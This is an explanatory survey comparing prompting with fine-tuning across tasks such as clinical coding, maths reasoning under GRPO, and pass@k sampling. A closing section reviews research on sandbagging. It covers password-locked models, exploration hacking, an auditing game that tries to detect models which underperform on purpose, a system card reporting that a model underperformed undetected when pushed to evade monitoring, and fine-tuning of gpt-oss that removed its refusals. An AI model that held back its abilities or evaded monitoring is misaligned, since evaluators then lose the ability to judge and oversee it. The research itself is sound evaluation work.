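The study gives good evidence that examples can convey part of an unwritten standard. Huynh and colleagues tried the same method on two sets of school essays that came with detailed rubrics. Removing the three scored example essays lowered agreement more (by 0.13 and 0.16) than replacing the detailed rubric with a generic one (by 0.08 and 0.12). A specialised fine-tuned model scored well above the prompted model on one set (0.749 against 0.638) and about the same on the other (0.658 against 0.663).

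### Clinical codes and the format of the answer

Medical coders turn a doctor's notes into standard codes for billing, choosing up to 12 from a list of about 72,000. Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, tested models on 120 notes that two experts had coded. Of the five prompts they tried with Claude Haiku 3, the simplest scored highest, with an F1 of 41.6. A prompt that combined detailed instructions with chain-of-thought reasoning scored 27.2.

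They then fine-tuned Haiku on just 67 notes, in four versions that differed only in what the model had to write.

| What the model writes | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, then description | 40.6 | 56.9 | 16.3 |
| Description, then code | 30.4 | 52.0 | 21.6 |
| Description only | 10.3 | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| Code only | 32.7 | 0.0 | −32.7 |

The best fine-tuned version scored 15.3 points higher than the best prompt, but the version trained only on codes scored exactly zero. Someone who had tried only that version would have concluded that fine-tuning destroys the model's ability to produce correct codes. Haiku could produce many correct codes before training, so the zero suggests that training broke its output in some way. Adding descriptions to the training text connects each code to its meaning, which may be why so few examples were enough.

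Some of the errors came from rules that the simple prompt left out. A coder should not list a symptom if the note gives its cause, so difficulty walking needs no code when a damaged disc in the spine explains it. In outpatient notes, coders should also list only confirmed diagnoses. Coders already know and teach these rules, so a prompt can state them. The detailed prompt with reasoning raised the score of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a stronger model, from 39.8 to 55.6, almost level with the fine-tuned Haiku. The same prompt made Haiku's results worse, so, as at Airbnb, only the stronger model could use the long instructions.

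Other errors came from missing knowledge. Models often chose a code close to the right one, such as pain in the right knee when the note described the left. Yuan and colleagues added a step that looks up related codes in the official list and has a model choose among them by description. This raised the prompted Haiku's score to 47.2 and the fine-tuned version's to only 57.6, which reduced the gap to about ten points. The lookup step is more than a change of prompt, but it gives the model the missing facts without training.

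### When training doesn't supply the missing facts

Fine-tuning can also fail to fill a gap in knowledge. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, asked models about the US population, for example how likely it is that a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana. They compared the answers with large national surveys and gave each task a score of

$$S = 100 \cdot \max\left(1 - \frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{baseline}}},\ 0\right),$$

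where $D$ is the distance from the true distribution and the baseline is an uninformed guess, such as giving every answer the same probability. A score of zero means that the model did no better than the guess.

To see whether training would help, the researchers sampled 2,500 people from each of two health surveys and had another model turn each record into a short story about the person. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the stories. When they asked the models directly for probabilities on the drug survey, Llama improved on six of ten simple tasks and Mistral on three. On 33 harder tasks, which combined characteristics such as age, sex and education, both models scored zero before and after training. On the other survey, some scores rose and others fell, a few of them to zero.

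One likely reason is that 2,500 stories contain little information about any particular group. If 25 of the people belong to a group whose true rate is 30%, the rate among those 25 will typically be off by about nine points. The model also has to infer that rate from scattered stories. The test used a different format from the training data, as in the studies where models learned facts in one order and had to use them in another. Training on the questions might have worked better, but Plečko and colleagues wanted to know whether models learn frequencies from ordinary text.

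A developer who had the published rate could put it in the prompt. Finding it automatically may be harder. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 web access for 11 tasks on which it had scored zero, and it still scored zero on all of them.

### What a better prompt could supply

An output format is the easiest thing to put in a prompt. GPT-3's gap on RTE was probably mostly about format, unlike much of its gap on MNLI. Missing facts can also go in a prompt if they fit and the developer knows which ones the model needs. A prompt can convey a hidden standard only as far as experts can describe it or show it in examples, and only if the model is capable enough to apply the description. Only the gap that remains after a prompt has supplied as much of this as it can supports the claim that some tasks need training.

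The table gives the gap in points, with F1 and kappa multiplied by 100. The rows are only roughly comparable because they use different measures. "Same" marks a same-model comparison.

| Task | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Prompt effort | Training examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment documents | Best frontier model | Qwen3-235B | Expert prompts, then optimizers | Not reported | 6.5 |
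| Investment documents | Qwen3-235B | Same | Not stated, probably a plain prompt | Not reported | 39.9 |
| Court opinions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B | Official definitions, no tuning | About 500,000 over 260 tasks | 9 |
| Court opinions | Llama 3.1 8B | Same | Official definitions, no tuning | About 500,000 over 260 tasks | 28 |
| Airbnb's policy | Best commercial models | Gemma4-E2B | 2,700 words with worked examples | Hundreds of thousands | About 0 |
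| Airbnb's policy | Gemma4-E2B | Same | 400 words | Hundreds of thousands | 33.9 |
| Clinical coding | Claude Haiku 3 | Same | Best of five prompts | 67 | 15.3 |
| Essay scoring | Llama 3.1 8B | Same | One zero-shot prompt | About 1,400 scores on other rubrics | 13.1 |
| Interview scoring | Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 3.1 8B | Long search, three examples per criterion | About 800 answers | −30.5 |
| Population health | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Same | Two fixed question formats | 2,500 stories per survey | Mostly no gain |

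The most careful prompting is in the rows that compare different models, while most rows that compare a model with its own fine-tuned version have weak baselines. A better prompt would probably have closed much of the 40-point gap for Qwen and the 34-point gap for Gemma, although Airbnb's results with a longer prompt suggest that small models would gain less. Clinical coding has the best-tested baseline of the same-model rows, but five prompts without examples are far from a thorough search. A developer would learn more from running Bridgewater's expert prompts on Qwen before fine-tuning, with and without labelled documents, than from another comparison between companies' models.

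A developer can test whether the prompt conveys the experts' standard by giving it to a colleague who doesn't know the task and comparing the colleague's labels with the experts'. If the colleague does well and the model does badly, the prompt contains the standard, and a stronger model may be able to follow it. If the colleague makes the same mistakes as the model, the standard is probably missing from the prompt, and more examples or training are more likely to help than a stronger model.

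## Reasoning tasks and the effect of more sampling

Most maths and programming problems have right or wrong answers, which a computer can often check, rather than a hidden standard like the one Bridgewater's investors apply. A model without fine-tuning can therefore also catch up with a fine-tuned one by making more attempts. When Codex and its fine-tuned version each had a hundred attempts at a programming problem, fine-tuning still added 7.3 points. But since 2025, studies of reinforcement fine-tuning have often found that the trained model scores higher than its base model when each has one attempt, but lower when each has many.

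### How GRPO works

Most of these studies train with GRPO. As in the support-ticket example, the model answers each problem several times, usually 8 or 16, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so an answer with score $r_i$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong) has an advantage of

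$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If one answer in a group of eight is right, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are right, each right answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

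Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare right answer, but only if it appears in the group. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight contains no right answer 92% of the time, as Zhou (2026) calculates in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*. (RLVR, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for reinforcement fine-tuning with automatically checked answers.) Yet 256 answers from the same model would have a 92% chance of including at least one that is right.

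### Where the base model overtakes

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. For maths, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B on six benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH500 and the 2024 AIME. They also tested two programming models and one that solves maths problems that include pictures. They gave each model the same zero-shot prompt before and after training and did not search for a better one. Only the trained models had learned from labelled problems.

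With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher than the base models, in one case by nearly 30 points. Their lead shrank with more attempts, and the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, another maths benchmark, the 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each. Results on programming and image tasks followed the same pattern.

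Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and testing it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in the score with one attempt and barely lowered the score with 256 attempts. The next 300 steps raised the one-attempt score by 3.2 points but lowered the 256-attempt score by 4.4 points.

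Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes a model more likely to give right answers that it could already produce, but adds no new ones. The overlap between the problems the two models solved supports this. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once and the trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a range of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions about as high a probability as the solutions it was most likely to write itself, though this check covered only two problems.

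By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts. Those solutions could have contained methods that the base model would rarely have tried.

### From pass@1 to pass@64

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. This chance rises quickly with $k$ even when $p$ is small, so pass@64 depends mostly on how many problems the model has any reasonable chance of solving.

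In a hypothetical example, a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 5% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero, because the groups of answers sampled for the second problem during training never included a correct one, while training on other problems kept changing the weights.

| | Before training | After training | Gap in points |
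|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, one attempt | 30% | 90% | 60 |
| Second problem, one attempt | 5% | 0% | −5 |
| pass@1 | 17.5% | 45% | 27.5 |
| pass@64 | 98.1% | 50% | −48.1 |

Real changes are less extreme. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 7,500 maths problems and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH500. The base model had no labelled examples or optimized prompt.

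| Attempts | Base model | After GRPO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 13.0 |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 0.8 |
| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% | −2.5 |
| 64 | 94.0% | 91.0% | −3.0 |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | −3.2 |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model makes 37% fewer errors than the base model. With 64 attempts, the trained model leaves 9% of the problems unsolved, compared with 6% for the base model.

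### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A right answer can come from wrong reasoning, and luck matters more as the number of attempts grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 guesses would include it 99% of the time. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), which presents a method for models to improve by training on problems they make themselves, leaves multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results.

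*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure than pass@k, which counts an attempt only if the answer is right and another model judges the reasoning correct. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a reinforcement-trained version on five maths benchmarks. They found that the base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, so they argue that ordinary pass@k is a misleading measure of what training does.

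Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that correct answers could come from luck, so they read the successful solutions to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. In these small samples, luck helped both models about equally.

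Human readers can miss errors too. Yue and colleagues print two solutions as examples of the base model's correct reasoning, but one of them reaches the right answer, 73, only because two arithmetic errors cancel out. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the difference between them is still right. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a worse case, apparently from the same problem, in which a model calculates that x is −827 and then writes 73 in the next step.

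However, the base models also overtook the trained ones in programming. Luck can't explain those results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance.

### Does longer training add new abilities?

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL, a 2025 recipe for running reinforcement learning much longer than usual. Its developers reported that the trained model could solve more problems than its base model even when both had many attempts. This seems to contradict the GRPO run above, where longer training lowered pass@256.

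Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, think both results can be right. They pretrained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits far more common than others, and then trained it further with GRPO. Further training on mostly common digits reduced pass@k. Training on mostly rare digits raised pass@k at first, but it then fell as the network forgot the common ones. They also found that training language models on a mixture of problems mainly improved results on the easy ones. If they are right, long training should help most on unfamiliar tasks, where the base model has little to forget. On maths, where a base model can already solve most problems given enough attempts, the losses can outweigh the gains.

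Chen and colleagues found such gains and losses in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more stopped being solvable. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

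They then changed the training to focus on problems where few or none of the eight answers were right. When all eight are wrong, their method makes those answers less likely, whereas GRPO makes no update. The resulting model beat the base model on MATH500 at every number of attempts, by 11.1 points at one attempt, 0.8 at 64 and 0.4 at 256. On the 2025 AIME, its lead at 64 attempts was 9.9 points, or about three of the 30 problems.

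Zhou treats the hardest problems in almost the opposite way. If the base model fails a problem all eight times, the method keeps the trained model's answers to it close to the base model's. This also gave higher pass@1 and pass@256 than ordinary GRPO in three runs with Qwen2.5-7B. The losses at large k therefore seem to come at least partly from how developers run GRPO rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

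The largest gain at many attempts came from a method that used a teacher model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on the teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems and then ran GRPO. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. As with the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, some of the new ability probably came from the teacher.

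Results from newer models are mixed. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports on reinforcement learning with base models of 104 billion and one trillion weights. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. A version of Qwen3-8B trained with *INFUSER* outscored its base model on four maths tests at every number of attempts up to 128. On a test of general reasoning, however, the base model caught up at four attempts.

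In all of these studies, training improves first-attempt success much more reliably than it makes new problems solvable. For example, Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 73 to 100 labelled problems from an invented counting task. This raised the average success rate of a single attempt from 42.5% to 70–77%. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98.0% of the test problems and the trained versions solved 95.7–96.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

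### Better first answers without training

The first-attempt gap depends on how the base model chooses its tokens. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the choice less random by favouring the most probable tokens. In Chaudhry's test, the gap was 28 to 35 points when the models sampled at full randomness. It was 7 to 12 points when they always took the most probable token, with the base model scoring 67.3% and the trained versions 74–79%.

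Part of the gain from training can also come from formatting. In one run, Chaudhry rewarded the model for clearly stating a final answer, whether or not it was right. This raised the success rate of randomly sampled answers from 42.5% to 60.3%, a gain at least half as large as the one from GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

A better prompt might also have closed some of this gap. Yue and colleagues left worked examples out of the base models' prompts so that the examples wouldn't affect the reasoning. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer worked solutions in the prompt generally raise base models' scores on MATH500. None of these studies ran a prompt optimizer, although in another study a prompt optimized with GEPA scored lower than GRPO training on AIME-2025.

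*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) goes further than lowering the temperature. Its method aims to favour whole answers to which the base model assigns high probability, by sampling each complete answer $x$ in proportion to $p(x)^4$, where $p(x)$ is the model's probability for $x$.

Low temperature does something similar, but one token at a time. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one solution. The second has a probability of 0.6 and leads to two solutions, each with an overall probability of 0.3. Raising the first-token probabilities to the fourth power makes the model choose the first opening only 16% of the time. Raising the probabilities of the complete solutions to the fourth power instead makes it choose that opening 61% of the time, because it leads to the single most probable solution.

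A program can't list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate this with a procedure they call power sampling:

1. The base model writes the first 192 tokens of an answer at low temperature.
2. The program picks a random point in the text, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program keeps the new version $x'$ instead of the old one $x$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^4}{p(x)^4}\cdot\frac{q(x \mid x')}{q(x' \mid x)}\right).$$

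4. After ten rounds of rewriting, the model adds another 192 tokens and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

Here $q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$, and the second fraction corrects for the model proposing some versions more often than others. If each version is equally likely to be proposed from the other, a new version half as probable as the old one has a one-in-16 chance of replacing it. The procedure uses no labelled examples and doesn't check whether an answer is right.

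The table compares it with GRPO on MATH500 and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The GRPO model had been trained on the MATH training set. All scores are for a single final answer.

| Model | Test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
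| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO training scores 28.9 points higher on MATH500 than ordinary sampling, 9.5 higher than low-temperature sampling and 3.7 higher than power sampling. Lowering the temperature, the simplest change, therefore closes two-thirds of the gap between ordinary sampling and GRPO. The HumanEval scores don't measure the gain from task fine-tuning, because GRPO trained the model on maths, not programming. The Phi results are also weak evidence of what good training could do, since GRPO added less than a point even on maths.

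The base score varies between studies much more than the trained score does. Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, while Karan and Du measured 49.8% with ordinary sampling and 62.8% at low temperature. After GRPO, the scores in the two studies were 74.4% and 74.0%. The gain from GRPO on nominally the same model and test is therefore 40, 24 or 11 points, depending on how the researchers prompted and sampled the base model.

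### Comparing the two sides fairly

Power sampling is expensive because the model keeps rewriting its answer. With ten rounds per block and answers averaging 679 tokens on MATH500, Karan and Du estimate the cost at

$$\frac{10 \times 679}{4 \times 192} \approx 8.84$$

times the tokens of an ordinary answer. The GRPO model answered only once. To make the computation equal, it would need about nine answers and a way to choose among them, such as taking the most common result. Karan and Du don't report this comparison, so their scores show how much better a base model can do with extra computation, but not that it matches GRPO at equal cost.

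Training needs computation too, but only once. Karan and Du estimate that answering a set of problems with power sampling takes roughly as much computation as one pass of GRPO training over a set of the same size. Someone with a few hundred problems might prefer to sample, while a company that answers millions of questions would soon use less computation overall by training.

Giving one model more attempts than the other can reverse a result. In Chen and colleagues' MATH500 results, the base model with four attempts beats the trained model with one by 6.3 points, but the trained model is slightly ahead when both get four. Models given the same number of attempts may still use different amounts of computation, because trained models often write more. Karan and Du's GRPO model averaged 671 tokens per answer on MATH500, 12% more than its base model.

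A comparison with several attempts must also state how the system chooses its final answer. The assumption behind pass@k, that someone can pick out a right answer, is realistic for a programmer with good unit tests or an attacker who can see whether an exploit works. In these cases, a base model with many attempts may be as capable as a trained one. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to study what a model can solve given many attempts, not how useful it is in practice.

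Without a way to check answers, a user might take the most common one. In the two-problem example, the base model would probably solve the first problem this way, because the right answer, at 30% of attempts, is likely to be the most common if the wrong answers are scattered. It would almost certainly fail on the second, where only one answer in 20 is right. It would then solve one of the two problems, the same as the trained model, and its 48-point lead at 64 attempts would disappear. The method of choosing an answer can also matter more than the training. For o1-ioi, the selection system added three times as many rating points as the extra training on programming.

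*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that pass@k approaches 100% as attempts increase if the model has any chance of solving each problem. It proposes measuring the share of problems that a model solves with at least a chosen probability. In the example, the trained model solves one of the two problems whether the threshold is 50% or 5%, while the base model solves neither at 50% and both at 5%. The software company can't check 64 different labels for every support ticket, so it would want a high threshold. At a high threshold, the trained model's lead is real even if the base model could have produced all the same answers.

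## Models that hold back what they can do

In the comparisons so far, a low prompted score meant that the prompt was poor or that the model lacked the ability. A low score could also mean that the model held back. Researchers call this sandbagging when it is strategic, for example when a model answers worse because it recognises a safety test. A sandbagging model could seem harmless in a test for dangerous abilities and then show those abilities after release.

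*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandbagging that developers induce, by instruction or training, from sandbagging that comes from a model's own learned objectives. Most experiments on recovering hidden abilities study the first kind, because a researcher who has hidden an ability knows how much there is to recover.

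### Abilities locked behind a password

In the founding experiment, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the hidden ability by fine-tuning without the password.

Suppose someone locks the support-ticket model in this way. With the password, it labels 85% of tickets correctly, but the best prompt the company can find without it reaches 55%. Fine-tuning on a few correctly labelled tickets raises the score to 82%. With these invented numbers, the share of the hidden ability that training recovered is

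$$\frac{S_{\text{after training}} - S_{\text{locked}}}{S_{\text{password}} - S_{\text{locked}}} = \frac{82 - 55}{85 - 55} = 90\%.$$

Fine-tuning has added nothing beyond the best possible prompt. The password is also a prompt, and it scores 85% without containing any information about tickets. The measured fine-tuning gap is still 27 points, because the prompt search fell 30 points short of that score and training fell 3 points short. In an ordinary comparison, nobody knows either shortfall. With a locked model, researchers know the full score, so they can measure how much a method fails to recover.

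Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion weights to hide their ability on four realistic tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Few-shot examples in the prompt didn't restore the hidden ability, and the only prompts that helped contained something very close to the password. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked much better.

| Task | Problems in the dataset | Effect of fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
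|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Close to full recovery, mostly from very few demonstrations |
| Competition maths | 12,500 | Close to full recovery, mostly from very few demonstrations |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | Quick gains, but well short of full recovery |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 15,439 | Close to full recovery, but only with a few hundred demonstrations |

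On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU probably needed more demonstrations because each answer is one letter, which carries less information and is easier to memorise.

Training on demonstrations from one branch of maths also restored performance on the others. When the researchers locked a model on both code and maths, training on demonstrations of one also raised scores on the other. Coding examples can't have taught the model much maths, so training must have restored an ability it already had. This is clearer evidence of existing ability than GPT-3's gain on MNLI, which could have come from learning the task.

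### Where fine-tuning recovered less

The quality of the demonstrations limited what fine-tuning could recover. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker and often wrong model, the unlocked model did better than Llama 7B but often scored far below what it achieved with the password, however many demonstrations it received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that in 2024 Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Their result weakens the conclusions of such a test, because the newer model may be able to do more than the older one could demonstrate.

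The results were similar when models had to explain what was wrong with a program. Further training had made the strong model's explanations better than the dataset's reference explanations, so fine-tuning on the references could not restore full performance. Fine-tuning on the strong model's own explanations restored almost all of it.

An evaluator may have no good demonstrations, especially of abilities beyond those of human experts. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore tried methods that need only a way to check answers. In the simplest, the model attempts many problems, trains on its correct attempts and repeats. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and program explanations when the locked model was imitating a weak model that was sometimes right. It worked less well on maths, where the imitated model was almost never right. When the locked model had learned to produce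 random text, it made no correct attempts to train on.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) altered models so that reinforcement fine-tuning failed altogether, but supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored the models' ability. They point out that such examples may not be available for the abilities that evaluators most want to test. A flat score during reinforcement fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

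### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning on harder locks

A password lock may be unusually easy to undo, so in *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) also tested models altered by circuit-breaking. This training method redirects a model's internal signals, in this case when the password is missing. They compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals as it runs without changing its weights.

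On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. Combining methods also seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues advise evaluators to fine-tune whenever they can, because it makes the results more trustworthy.

Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions here but not in the earlier study, where the MMLU models had been trained to resist a few-shot prompt. How much performance prompting recovers evidently depends on how the model was locked. According to the earlier study, its models are a poor test of prompting methods because no special effort was made to have them resist such methods.

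Contrary to the earlier finding, steering can recover hidden performance in password-locked models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tested another form of steering on 11 such models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. It recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. On the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. It did not restore the circuit-broken models.

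In these tests, the method took its settings from the same model running with the password, which a real evaluator would not have. Le and colleagues mention that the settings might also come from a few honest examples. Their result shows that recovering a locked ability doesn't always require changing the model's weights, but fine-tuning still has the most evidence behind it when nobody knows the password.

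### An auditing game

Evaluators also need to know which models are holding back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game the UK AI Security Institute used to test this. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to find out which were sandbagging. The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were both made from Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking puzzles.

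The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying prompts and examining internal signals, but it classified only one of the five models correctly. Cedar gained less from new prompts than some honest models did, so the team wrongly concluded that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed.

The blue team then had 80 more hours and could now train the models. For each test they tried, they fine-tuned the model on one correct solution written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply, even above its scores with the password, and the team recognised it as a sandbagger. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking puzzles.

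After the game, the researchers did train Oak, and training on one demonstration raised its score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. By the formula above, training recovered about 270% of what Oak was hiding, so about 22 points of the gain must have another source. Fine-tuning may have taught Oak to handle the puzzles better than it ever had. Luck may also have contributed, because the method kept whichever version of the model scored highest on the test itself.

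Honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on a hard science exam, and the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks, whether the demonstration came from those tasks or from a coding test. A large gain is therefore poor evidence that a model was sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, since the prompted score was too low either way.

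Taylor and colleagues recommend training on examples of the task that the evaluation tests. Demonstrations of other tasks helped with Cedar but not with narrow sandbagging like Oak's. Training the models to stop refusing requests recovered nothing from either, because neither was openly refusing.

### From altered models to ordinary ones

These experiments test whether a method finds an ability that is known to be there. They don't estimate how large the gap is for an ordinary release, because their designers set the gap when they chose which weaker model to imitate. The auditing game also required at least 10 points of underperformance on one task.

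Fine-tuning may also work better on password-locked models than on models that sandbag without being deliberately trained to. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong behaviour directly into most of their models, which may have made it easier to recover. Whether a model underperforms could also depend on its situation in more complicated ways than whether the prompt contains a password. In a small test with 18-million-parameter models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as those locked afterwards, though all of them eventually unlocked. Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results.

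The experiments may understate what fine-tuning can do. They mostly test whether training recovers performance that the right prompt could have produced, but fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. Oak's extra 22 points may be an example.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform on evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that the model sandbags by default. But it makes reading a model's written reasoning a less dependable way to catch sandbagging, which strengthens the case for checking with fine-tuning as well.

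### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The closest thing to a measurement for an ordinary model comes from OpenAI. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download and retrain, the company tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They fine-tuned the model for biology and cybersecurity, mainly by reinforcement learning, and compared the model before and after this training.

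In biology, further training substantially raised scores on many tests. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from web browsing. On one test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. That gap is a poor measure of how much biology the model learned. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, where refusals were not the main obstacle, despite extra training in that skill.

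In cybersecurity, training on 264 hacking-competition challenges raised the score on professional-level challenges slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training could not raise the score by removing refusals. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and it had already been trained extensively to use tools. Supervised fine-tuning and methods for choosing among several attempts added no more than four points.

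OpenAI did not run the experiment for self-improvement, the third risk area it tracks. It judged that the model was far from the danger threshold and that modest fine-tuning was unlikely to bring it much closer. This prediction is untested, though plausible given the cybersecurity result.

These comparisons use the same model, so they come closer to measuring the fine-tuning gap than most evidence on frontier risks. But they don't compare fine-tuning with best-effort prompting, because Wallace and colleagues did not report a thorough prompt search for the original model. They also don't give a true upper limit on scores, because the training dataset was fairly small, the tools were simple, and the researchers say that more elaborate tools or further pretraining might have raised the scores.

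The small cybersecurity gain also fits the earlier evidence that task fine-tuning helps a model less if its developer has already trained it on similar work. If that is the reason, the result is weak evidence about older models or models without such training, and later models could also respond differently.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was less capable overall than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. They also found that it was only marginally ahead of other open models in biology. They had not fine-tuned those other models, so the comparison probably overstates how much more dangerous gpt-oss was. That bias supports the conclusion that releasing gpt-oss added little risk beyond that of the models already available, though it leaves open how dangerous all of these models could become with training.

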